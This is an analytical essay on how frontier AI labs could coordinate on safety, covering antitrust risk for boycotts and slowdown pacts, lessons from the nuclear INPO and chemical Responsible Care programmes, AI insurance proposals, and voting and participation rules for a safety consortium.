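In the five-lab example, the other four paid lab E least when they could exclude it from the benefits of the rule, but excluding it may expose them to a lawsuit over a group boycott, which is an agreement among companies not to deal with another company. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Allied's case that efforts to enforce a private standard get stricter scrutiny than an agreement on the standard alone. It cited a 1961 case in which gas suppliers had allegedly refused to provide gas for burners that their trade association had not approved.

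Exclusion is not always unlawful. In a 1985 case about a purchasing cooperative for stationery shops, the Court declined to condemn an expulsion automatically because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete. Withholding a safety certificate from a lab that refuses the test should usually be defensible if any lab can take the test on equal terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all rent computing power to AI developers, would run a much greater legal risk if they agreed not to serve that lab, though each could decide independently to refuse.

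Access to a powerful model is a harder case. Anthropic set up the Project Glasswing consortium so that members could use its Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that, according to a ProMarket analysis, this exclusive arrangement could violate the Sherman Act. That is a commentator's view, and no court has tested it. A company can normally choose its own customers, so a challenger would have to show that the members had agreed to shut others out.

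A more valuable excludable benefit is therefore better at deterring free riders, but it also gives a firm that is denied the benefit a stronger legal claim.

### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress reduced the legal risk to standards bodies with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work by the rule of reason. If the body has also notified the Justice Department and the FTC of that work in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses from it, plus costs. Indian Head originally sued the NFPA as well as Allied. If the Act had existed then and the NFPA had given notice, the NFPA's exposure would have been about $3.8 million instead of $11.4 million.

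Allied would still have faced the full amount, because the Act does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body. It also does not cover price-fixing, dividing markets, or exchanging commercial information that the standard does not reasonably require. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of those affected, follow due process, allow appeals and work by consensus. Consensus means general agreement with an attempt to resolve objections, so a body can qualify without giving any member a veto. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may find it hard to show a balance of interests if those three companies control it.

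The 2004 Act amended an older law that gives similar protection to joint research and production. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the amended law offers only partial protection to labs that agree to slow down.

### Sharing warnings and agreeing on speed

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the companies needed no waiver to do so, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Sam Altman had also said that OpenAI need not wait for one. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a joint slowdown.

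Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. His position is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's than it looks, because the waiver would also let labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

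Antitrust officials have made roughly the same distinction. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that warnings about a model's weaknesses or misuse are similar, but that agreements on release dates, training investment or the speed of development come closer to what the law forbids. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Former FTC chair Lina Khan also opposed special treatment, but she was talking about laws against dangerous or defective products. Those laws let an agency investigate a lab for releasing an unsafe model even if it doesn't suspect collusion.

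On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services filed an antitrust suit in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, which they say would make their subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

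The plaintiffs' legal theory fits the Allied Tube ruling well, but their evidence looks weak. It consists largely of Amodei's essay, his rivals' approving replies and the employees' July statement, and none of the executives publicly promised to slow down if the others did. A court may well decide that the executives had no agreement. But if a lab formally made its slowdown conditional on its rivals' acceptance, future plaintiffs could point to something much closer to an agreement.

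The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on possible new guidelines but did not indicate whether or when they would issue any, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, said his staff monitored collaboration among AI companies. His remark came closer to describing an inquiry into collusion than the request for comments, which was a consultation about policy, but he did not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

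In September the Justice Department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred some form of guidance to an exemption, partly because agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would go further by creating a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. As reported, it would not protect an agreement on pace.

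European law is no more favorable to such an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms. But in 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition over technology that cleans diesel exhaust, even though they had not fixed prices. The case is a warning but not a close precedent, because the carmakers had agreed to do less for the public than they could have, whereas labs that slowed down would say they were doing more.

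When the law is uncertain, a lab that would prefer not to cooperate can say that its lawyers will not allow an agreement, and its rivals cannot easily tell whether that is the real reason. One check is whether the lab has asked the Justice Department, which will review a proposed collaboration and state whether it intends to challenge it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the department's antitrust work, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Five days after Amodei's essay, he said that no one had requested a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Both accounts can be true if the companies went to other officials first,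 and five days is too short a time to judge the companies by.

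## Nuclear and chemical industry safety programmes

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to punish a firm that refuses a safety rule, but in the American nuclear industry an insurer and a federal regulator could pressure such a firm instead. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities set up in 1979, spent three years pressing one stubborn member to run its plant properly, and the member gained nothing by resisting. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, had no comparable outside backing, and there is no good evidence that it reduced pollution. The two industries also differed in how much their firms competed, so it is hard to tell how well the nuclear model would work for AI.

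### How the nuclear institute worked

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident at one utility's plant hurt the whole industry. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) said afterwards that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes the remark from Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

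INPO sent teams to each plant to watch the staff at work. The teams reported their findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting, and INPO gave the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. INPO kept the ratings confidential, but according to Rees its president showed them to the assembled chief executives at private meetings, so each knew how the others had done.

The ratings also mattered to the plants' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the arrangement in a letter about Philadelphia Electric, which the utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the regulator. In November 1984 the company had agreed, as a condition of insurance, to let INPO send the insurer every evaluation of its plants. A utility that left INPO would have had no new evaluations to send, so it would have had to persuade the insurer to drop the condition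 or find cover elsewhere.

The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could shut a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators told the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric that performance at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was declining. Managers at the plant were reluctant to enforce high standards, partly because they thought head office might overrule them. INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. The company's management was so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter about it.

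In April 1986 Pate met the chief executive privately to discuss a recent error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Other plants had made similar errors, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. By then INPO had raised the rating to 4.

Late in 1986 the Philadelphia Electric Company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told management how the operators were behaving, and when nothing improved, they told the NRC. Operators had been sleeping on shift, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because the agency "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run it safely (NRC, *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart*,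 1988).

INPO had been warning the company for more than two years by then, without much effect. If King and Lenox meant this shutdown, INPO played a smaller part in it than they suggest. The engineers' reports led to the order, and Pate's harshest criticism reached the NRC ten months later.

The company kept resisting after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, INPO set up a panel of five industry advisers, but the company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August without giving the panel a proper chance to review it. Pate told a committee of the company's board that any improvements were unlikely to last, because head office had not changed its approach. In September the company nonetheless told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant. The NRC's chairman rebuked the executives, and his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard him give, according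 to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO rated the plant 5 again. When its team described further problems in October, the chief executive asked why it was telling him about them, since the company had just reorganised.

In December the company refused to let INPO see its interviews with staff about the sleeping. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted, and three days later an INPO manager read them. At least one employee had described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others mentioned video games and rubber-band fights.

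Pate set all this out in a letter to the board committee on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, but held head office responsible for it. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners (all INPO members) and the heads of the NRC. The company could have refused, but that would have been hard to defend while the plant was shut and every director was about to receive a copy.

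Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January. He thought it raised no new substantive issues but wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility. Five days later he resigned, according to TMIA (2019), a local campaign group. The NRC noted that the company's restart plan dealt with INPO's findings as well as the NRC's own, and it allowed the plant to reopen in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million.

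Most of this account comes from Pate, who had an interest in showing that INPO had been right. But Austin's covering letter confirms the outline, including the failure of the company's earlier attempts to fix the plant.

### Responsible Care and its effect on pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body for chemical companies, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

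Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes did not require companies to cut pollution by any particular amount. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". As of 2000 the association had not expelled anyone for falling short, partly because of competition law.

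King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They took each facility's releases of 246 chemicals from a government register and weighted them by toxicity:

$$E = \sum_c \frac{e_c}{q_c}$$

Here $e_c$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ that the facility released, and $q_c$ is the spill size at which a company must report an emergency. A pound of arsenic therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because large plants and some branches of the industry pollute more, King and Lenox measured how far each facility was above or below the level expected for its size and branch. They counted a firm as improving if its average score, weighted by the size of its facilities, fell from one year to the next.

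Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in their branch, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. But that method relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. It could easily have missed an effect in either direction. Members may also have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study does support the conclusion that membership didn't speed up improvement. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the period.

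In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used facts about a company's other plants to try to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, but it should not directly change how much Dow's plant in Louisiana pollutes. In a working paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution on average for a plant of a given size. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's normal progress, and their published estimate was higher.

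The same two economists found a better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Members may have tried harder to prevent explosions than to cut emissions, because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant, whereas its neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions.

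Responsible Care may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the programme began. That would give companies a good reason to keep the programme going whether or not it reduced pollution.

### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that outside auditors would have to certify members' headquarters and facilities, according to Quality Digest. The requirement took effect in 2005. King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would help distinguish clean firms from dirty ones and make sanctions possible.

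Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) detected no effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

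This may be because auditors certify that a company has a suitable management system, which the American Chemistry Council emphasises is flexible enough for each company's needs. A plant can presumably pass without cutting its emissions by any particular amount. The audits required by the White House accord on AI could have the same problem.

### What a firm lost by staying out

A chemical company could do quite well outside the association. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that firms get many of the benefits of membership, such as the results of lobbying, without joining. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, much of the harm falls on the industry as a whole. Most chemical firms never joined. The association therefore had little to threaten a member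 with, since expulsion would only have put that firm in the position most of the industry had chosen.

A nuclear utility's fallback was much worse. If it left INPO, it risked its insurance and was likely to attract the NRC's attention. The effect on bargaining is easy to see in the five-lab example. When the other four labs could proceed and leave E with nothing, they paid it 0.8 to join. Suppose that staying out also costs E its insurance, which is worth 5 to it. E's fallback is now −5, and by the same formula its payment becomes

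$$T = -5 + \frac{25 - 11}{5} - 1 = -3.2.$$

E would have to give the others 3.2 to be let in, which in practice might mean accepting a stricter inspection than it wanted.

Weak competition may also explain INPO's success. American utilities of the 1980s mostly sold electricity in their own territories at state-regulated prices, so a utility could help another improve its plant without losing customers. King and Lenox mention this alongside the NRC's power and the small number of nuclear companies. With only two industries to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

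Peach Bottom gives some reason to think that weak competition was not enough to make utilities follow INPO's advice. Philadelphia Electric had little to fear from the other utilities as competitors, yet it brushed off that advice before the NRC shut the plant and for months afterwards. But weak competition probably made it easier for INPO to work at all. Two executives from other utilities joined INPO's team in October 1987 and examined the company's management from the inside. An AI lab would be far more reluctant to admit executives from a rival that wants its customers and its unreleased models. A lab might also gain customers from a rival's accident, even if the accident brought stricter rules for everyone, so labs have less stake in one another's safety than the utilities had.

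### An insurer for AI developers

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether insurers could help regulate frontier AI. Insurance can make a firm less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage. It reduces harm only if the insurer more than makes up for this, for example by inspecting the firm, charging it more when it takes risks, or refusing to cover it. Sceptics note that some insurers have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance.

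Trout, who works at a company that insures AI risks, thinks the approach could work for catastrophic accidents at the largest AI developers. Trout proposes a law requiring these developers to buy insurance, designed so that they form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary.

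Trout does not expect this to happen without a mandate. Until there is one, an AI consortium lacks the excludable benefit that gave INPO some of its strength. A mandate would also prevent a lab from threatening to go uninsured if the inspections were too strict. Labs would still have some room to bargain, because a mutual with only a few members would be inspecting its own owners, who might all prefer a lenient inspector.

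### Did either programme give concessions?

Philadelphia Electric could delay the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by withholding documents, and it could ignore INPO's advice, but it could not stop INPO from rating its plant or speaking to its board. The company wanted INPO to accept that the plant, not head office, was at fault. INPO refused, so the company won no concession.

Peach Bottom may not be typical of INPO's dealings with its members. The case became public because it went so badly. If another utility had privately persuaded INPO to give it a more lenient rating, outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

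Chemical companies had more power, because they could leave the association with little loss and the programme depended on enough of them staying. None of the studies reports that a company asked for a weaker code in return for staying. But members got codes without pollution targets, assessed their own progress and never faced expulsion, which is roughly what a company threatening to leave might have demanded. The association may have made the codes lenient to keep companies from leaving. But chemical executives made up its board and may have wanted lenient codes for their own companies anyway.

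## Rules that limit a member's power to block

The founders of an AI safety consortium can take away a member's veto by letting a majority decide, but a firm that loses a vote may then ignore the result or leave. The Responsible Care codes may have been lenient because chemical companies could likewise leave without losing much. Majority voting therefore works best when membership brings benefits that a firm would lose by leaving. Some firms will refuse to join without a veto, so a common compromise is to require unanimity for the founding rules and a majority for technical ones.

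### How many firms can block in a body of six

In a consortium of six firms, any one firm can block a measure under unanimity. Under a simple majority, a measure needs four votes to pass, so a firm needs two allies to block it. A two-thirds rule also requires four votes, so it differs from a simple majority only if someone else has a vote, such as an independent chair.

| Rule | Votes needed out of six | Firms that can block | Votes needed out of seven, with a voting chair | Firms that can block if the chair votes in favour |
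|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Simple majority | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The drafters also have to decide whether to count all members or only those who vote. If a measure needs the support of four of the six members, a firm that stays away in effect votes against it. If it needs two-thirds of the votes cast, a firm can't block it by staying away, but three firms could pass a measure at a meeting that only four attend. Each corporate group should have a single vote, or a firm could pack a meeting as the steel companies did.

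A bloc can still defeat proposals under majority rule. Three labs that publish their models' weights could vote down every test that is awkward for open models. A single holdout can also win allies by promising to support their measures next time.

### Why a firm might obey a vote it has lost

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask which voting rule suits a body that cannot enforce its decisions. In their model, a measure gives each member a benefit $B$ if everyone complies and nothing if anyone refuses. Complying costs $\theta_L$ for a member that favours the measure and $\theta_H$ for one that opposes it, and $B$ lies between the two. If someone could enforce the result, the best rule for $N$ members would require

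$$q^* = \left\lceil \frac{\theta_H - B}{\theta_H - \theta_L}\,N \right\rceil$$

votes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

If a measure gives each of six firms a benefit of 10 and costs each supporter 4 and each opponent 18, each supporter gains 6 and each opponent loses 8. The formula gives 3.4, which rounds up to four votes. With four supporters, the supporters gain 24 in total and the opponents lose 16, while with three, the supporters gain 18 and the opponents lose 24.

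Without enforcement, a firm that loses a vote can save 8 by refusing to comply. It will comply only if it expects future cooperation to be worth at least that much. Suppose each firm has an 80 per cent chance of favouring a given measure, independently of the others. A typical decision under the four-vote rule is then worth 3.3 to each firm, so the firm will comply if it values future cooperation at more than about 2.4 typical decisions.

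Raising the threshold to five makes compliance slightly less likely. The losing firm still saves 8 by refusing, but fewer worthwhile measures pass, so a typical decision is worth only 3.0 and the firm has less to lose. This is why Maggi and Morelli find no use for a threshold between the best majority and unanimity. Unanimity needs no enforcement because no firm has to obey a vote it lost, but a typical decision in this example is then worth only 1.6, less than half as much as under the four-vote rule.

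According to the model, majority voting suits bodies that decide often and whose members expect to stay and mostly agree. An AI consortium might decide often. Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO Proposes New US AI Standards Body Framework* reports that Demis Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to update its tests every quarter at first. Under a consensus rule, that schedule would give every member four chances a year to ask for a concession. But TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that he also thinks artificial general intelligence is "probably only a few short years away". A lab that expects to win the race to build it within those years has little reason to care about later votes.

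Companies have an advantage over the countries Maggi and Morelli considered, because they can sign contracts that courts enforce. A membership contract could oblige a firm to accept the results of votes it loses for as long as it remains a member, provided competition law allows what the contract requires.

### Starting without every firm

A firm can also block a pact by never joining. A minimum participation clause limits this power by letting the pact take effect once enough firms have signed, for example four of five named firms.

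Suppose, with invented odds, that each of the five joins independently with probability 0.8. If the pact needs all five, it takes effect with probability $0.8^5$, or 0.33. If four are enough, the probability is

$$0.8^5 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 \approx 0.74.$$

The clause also protects firms that sign early, because they do not have to follow the rule until enough rivals must follow it too. *Reaching for the Threshold*, a 2025 article on treaty ratification, presents such clauses as a way to deal with uncertainty about whether others will cooperate.

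Treaties differ in how many parties must join before they take effect. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) mentions a convention on the north-east Atlantic that needed all 13 parties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the consumption of the chemicals it covered. An AI pact could similarly take effect only once firms with two-thirds of the computing power used to train frontier models had joined. The drafters would have to check each firm's share first, because any firm with more than a third would have a veto.

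### Why a lower threshold can backfire

The odds above are calculated as if each firm decides independently, but firms often respond to the same events. An accident or a change of government might persuade all five to join or all five to refuse. If they always make the same choice and join with probability 0.8, each pact takes effect 80 per cent of the time, so the lower threshold makes no difference.

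The number of members a pact needs also affects whether a firm joins. Suppose joining costs a firm 5 and gives each of the five firms, including itself, a benefit worth 2. If all five join, each gains 10 − 5 = 5. When the pact needs all five, a firm that refuses gets nothing, so it does best to join. When the pact needs only four, a firm that expects the other four to join can get 8 by staying out. But if two firms try this, the pact fails and nobody gets anything.

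With these payoffs, a firm does equally well by joining or staying out when each of the others joins with probability 0.8. Firms that cannot agree on who gets to free-ride could therefore each end up joining with that probability, which is the one invented for the example. The pact that needs four firms would then take effect 74 per cent of the time. The pact that needs all five should always take effect, because no firm gains by refusing. If the firms could agree in advance which one stays out, the other four would join for certain and gain 3 each.

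A lower threshold helps against a firm that would refuse no matter what the others did, but it does harm when every firm wants the pact and would rather have the others bear the burden.

*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) tested this with 196 students in Hamburg. Groups of four played ten rounds. In each round, every student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot, which paid each of the four 0.4 for every token in it. Before deciding, students could join a pact whose members had to contribute all 20 tokens.

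| Signatures needed | Rounds in which the pact took effect | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 13.6 tokens |
| Three | 44% | 9.3 tokens |
| All four, then three if that failed | 53% | 12.4 tokens |

The differences in how often the pact took effect are not statistically significant, but contributions were significantly lower when three signatures were enough. In most pacts under that rule, one student stayed out, and these outsiders gave an average of only 2.5 tokens. When four signatures were required, the pact took effect 57 per cent of the time, as one would expect if each student joined independently with probability 0.87. If students had joined as readily when three were enough, the pact would have taken effect about 91 per cent of the time. It took effect less than half that often because students were less willing to join.

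The two-stage version did almost as well as requiring everyone to join. That is encouraging for drafters who want full membership but fear ending up with no pact, though the result assumes identical players and perfect enforcement.

In the experiments by McEvoy and colleagues, players voted on the threshold before deciding whether to join. Pacts formed most of the time when the group needed everyone's contribution to do as well as possible. When half the group was enough and players had adopted that threshold, pacts formed in only about half the trials. Some players apparently gave up money to stop others from free riding. Rival labs might do so even more readily, since a lab that avoids paying for testing can spend the savings on competing with labs that pay.

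Harstad's *Flexible Integration* finds that the best scheme of this kind has two thresholds for the number of members who want to take part. Nobody takes part if the number is below the lower threshold, everybody must if it is above the higher one, and only the willing do if it is in between. A voluntary consortium cannot impose the higher threshold, but a law could make a test compulsory once, say, five of the six leading labs had adopted it. Hassabis would make his test compulsory once it is reliable, rather than once enough labs have joined.

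### Giving firms a reason to stay

A country can usually withdraw from a treaty by giving notice, after which it no longer has to comply. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, infers that penalties for breaking a treaty achieve little unless something also deters countries from leaving. The treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by staying in and complying. The same applies to a consortium that firms may leave, even if courts would enforce its rules against members.

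The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out was credible because its parties would otherwise have lost production to those countries. When Russia looked likely to break its promises, the parties hinted that it would face restrictions too. Most punishments also hurt those who impose them, and harsher ones usually hurt them more. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good, because free riding is then so tempting that only very harsh penalties would deter it.

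Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. Karp and Simon's *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (2012) points out that the consensus that stable coalitions are small relies on particular mathematical examples. Six labs are better placed to sustain an agreement than 190 countries, because members of a small group who deal with each other often can return favours and retaliate.

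A consortium should therefore reserve for its members something they can withhold from others without doing themselves much harm. A safety certificate would work, and the clause might read: "Only a member whose model has passed the current test may call it certified." Warnings about attacks are a poor choice, because criminals could use an unwarned lab's model against everyone. Hassabis expects some labs to want the test because being tested would mark them as important. He called this a "prestige kind of asset", according to TechCentral.

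Prestige may not be enough for a lab facing a costly test. The insurance mandate that Trout proposed in 2025 would give the consortium much more to withhold. The certificate's value also depends on how many firms have one. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that tying a public good to trade leads at best to a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the others do. Similarly, customers may ignore a certificate that only one lab holds but insist on it once four labs hold it. However, if members make the certificate too valuable, they risk a claim that they are boycotting outsiders.

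A notice period stops a firm from threatening to leave just before a vote. The charter can require twelve months' notice, during which the firm must keep paying its dues and following the rules already in force. The delay is only a weak deterrent. A company that would save $10 million a year by leaving, and discounts the future at 10 per cent, values leaving today at $100 million and leaving in a year at about $90 million. The notice period mainly helps by giving the other members a year to adjust. A cautious firm could give notice on the day it joins and keep renewing it, so any firm that gives notice should lose its vote on new measures while the notice runs.

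The alternative is to keep every firm in by asking for very little. Barrett describes a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. Everyone signs the shallow treaty, but free riding persists because each party does too little. Barrett still favours breadth for problems such as climate change, where the total cost falls as more countries take part. A modest test that all six labs take may also be the better choice if the least careful lab is the most likely to cause a disaster.

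### Independent chairs and outside directors

A chair employed by one member can stall a measure by leaving it off the agenda, and can draft texts to suit that member. The charter can exclude from the role anyone who has worked for a member or owned its shares in the past three years. It should also give the chair a fixed term and let the members end it early only for misconduct, so that they can't remove a chair for an unwelcome decision.

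Giving outside directors a majority of board seats can remove the companies' formal veto. On a board with six company directors and seven outsiders, the outsiders could pass a measure by simple majority even if all six companies opposed it. TechCentral reports that the body Hassabis proposes would have an independent majority.

A board of outsiders can write a strict rule, but it still needs the companies to follow it. The chairs of the Do Not Track group, for example, rejected the advertisers' text but could not get websites to use their own. Outsiders also know less than the companies about unreleased models, and the companies may tell them less if they cannot control the board's decisions. The board will also need the companies' money, so the founders might collect three years' dues in advance.

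### Deadlines, side demands and written reasons

Delay helps the objector because the status quo continues in the meantime. A deadline changes this only if something other than the status quo takes effect when it passes. The EU's code of practice was more than two months late, and no substitute text took effect on the due date. A consortium could write a substitute into its rules: "If the board has not adopted a test by 1 June, the chair's latest published draft applies for one year."

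Capping the delay at six months instead of two years cuts what a company can gain by stalling by about three-quarters. But a firm that likes the default may refuse to compromise and simply wait for it to take effect. This gives the chair who writes the default a lot of power, though less because the default lapses after a year. Exemptions should also lapse after a year unless the board renews them. Otherwise, a member with a veto could keep every exemption it had won, as in Nunnari's model.

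The charter can also forbid a member to make its vote conditional on an unrelated matter, such as a board seat or a cloud contract. This rule is easy to evade, because a firm can say it objects to the test and raise the contract privately. The rule also prevents some trades that would help everyone. Maggi and Morelli find that if the winners of a vote can compensate the losers, majority rule can survive where it would otherwise break down. But a member that favours a measure may then vote against it in the hope of being paid. A published formula for sharing the audited cost of a test would permit compensation and leave members less to bargain over.

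Requiring members to publish their reasons for an objection makes it harder to stall quietly. The objector could have 14 days to describe the fault, with evidence, and propose wording that would fix it for all members. Details that might help attackers would go only to the chair.

Requiring written reasons won't reliably expose a bluff. *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, by Cope and Morrow, finds that states will reveal how they would trade one issue against another but not the least they would accept. Negotiators therefore cannot always tell a state that needs a concession from one that would ratify without it. Similarly, a lab's lawyers can produce a respectable technical objection whether or not the lab needs the concession. Requiring the firm to propose a repair that applies to everyone does make a bluff less profitable, since its rivals get the same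 relief. A drawback of written reasons is that a firm may find it embarrassing to back down from a position it has stated in public.

### Arbitration

Members can also block by refusing to find one another in breach. A committee with equal numbers on two sides can protect any firm by splitting evenly, as the Bangladesh accord's committee did. The charter can let either side take a complaint to binding arbitration if the board has not decided it within 60 days, whatever the reason.

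Arbitration is slow and expensive, and someone has to be willing to bring the case. A rival may keep quiet because it has broken the same rule, or complain too eagerly because the case would expose a competitor's product. Letting the independent chair bring cases would help with both problems.

Penalties of this kind apply only to firms that have promised something. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) give a reason to favor this limit in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model of an AI race, developers choose between safe work and faster, riskier work. Punishing all risky work also discourages risks worth taking. Results improve when developers can commit to safety and only those who break the commitment are slowed down as a penalty, while those who openly decline to commit go unpunished. Developers in the model meet in pairs,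 and a commitment stands only if both agree, so the model doesn't show how many firms a larger pact needs.

### The case for keeping a veto

A firm that expects its rivals to outvote it may prefer to stay out. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* examines committees whose members cooperate voluntarily. It finds that the groups with the least incentive to cooperate should get more votes than their stakes justify, and that some may need a veto if the committee cannot enforce its decisions. It can therefore be reasonable to give a reluctant lab a veto in return for its participation.

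Smaller firms have the most to lose under majority rule. Suppose a test benefits each of six labs by 10 and costs the four large ones 4 each, but costs the two small ones 14 each because they have fewer staff. The large labs gain 24 in total and the small ones lose 8. A majority would adopt the test, and the group would gain overall, but the small labs would be right to object. If the small labs had a veto, the large labs would have to compensate them or make the test cheaper to run. Maggi and Morelli argue for majority voting on the assumption that no member knows which side of future votes it will be on. Their argument is much weaker if the same two labs lose every time.

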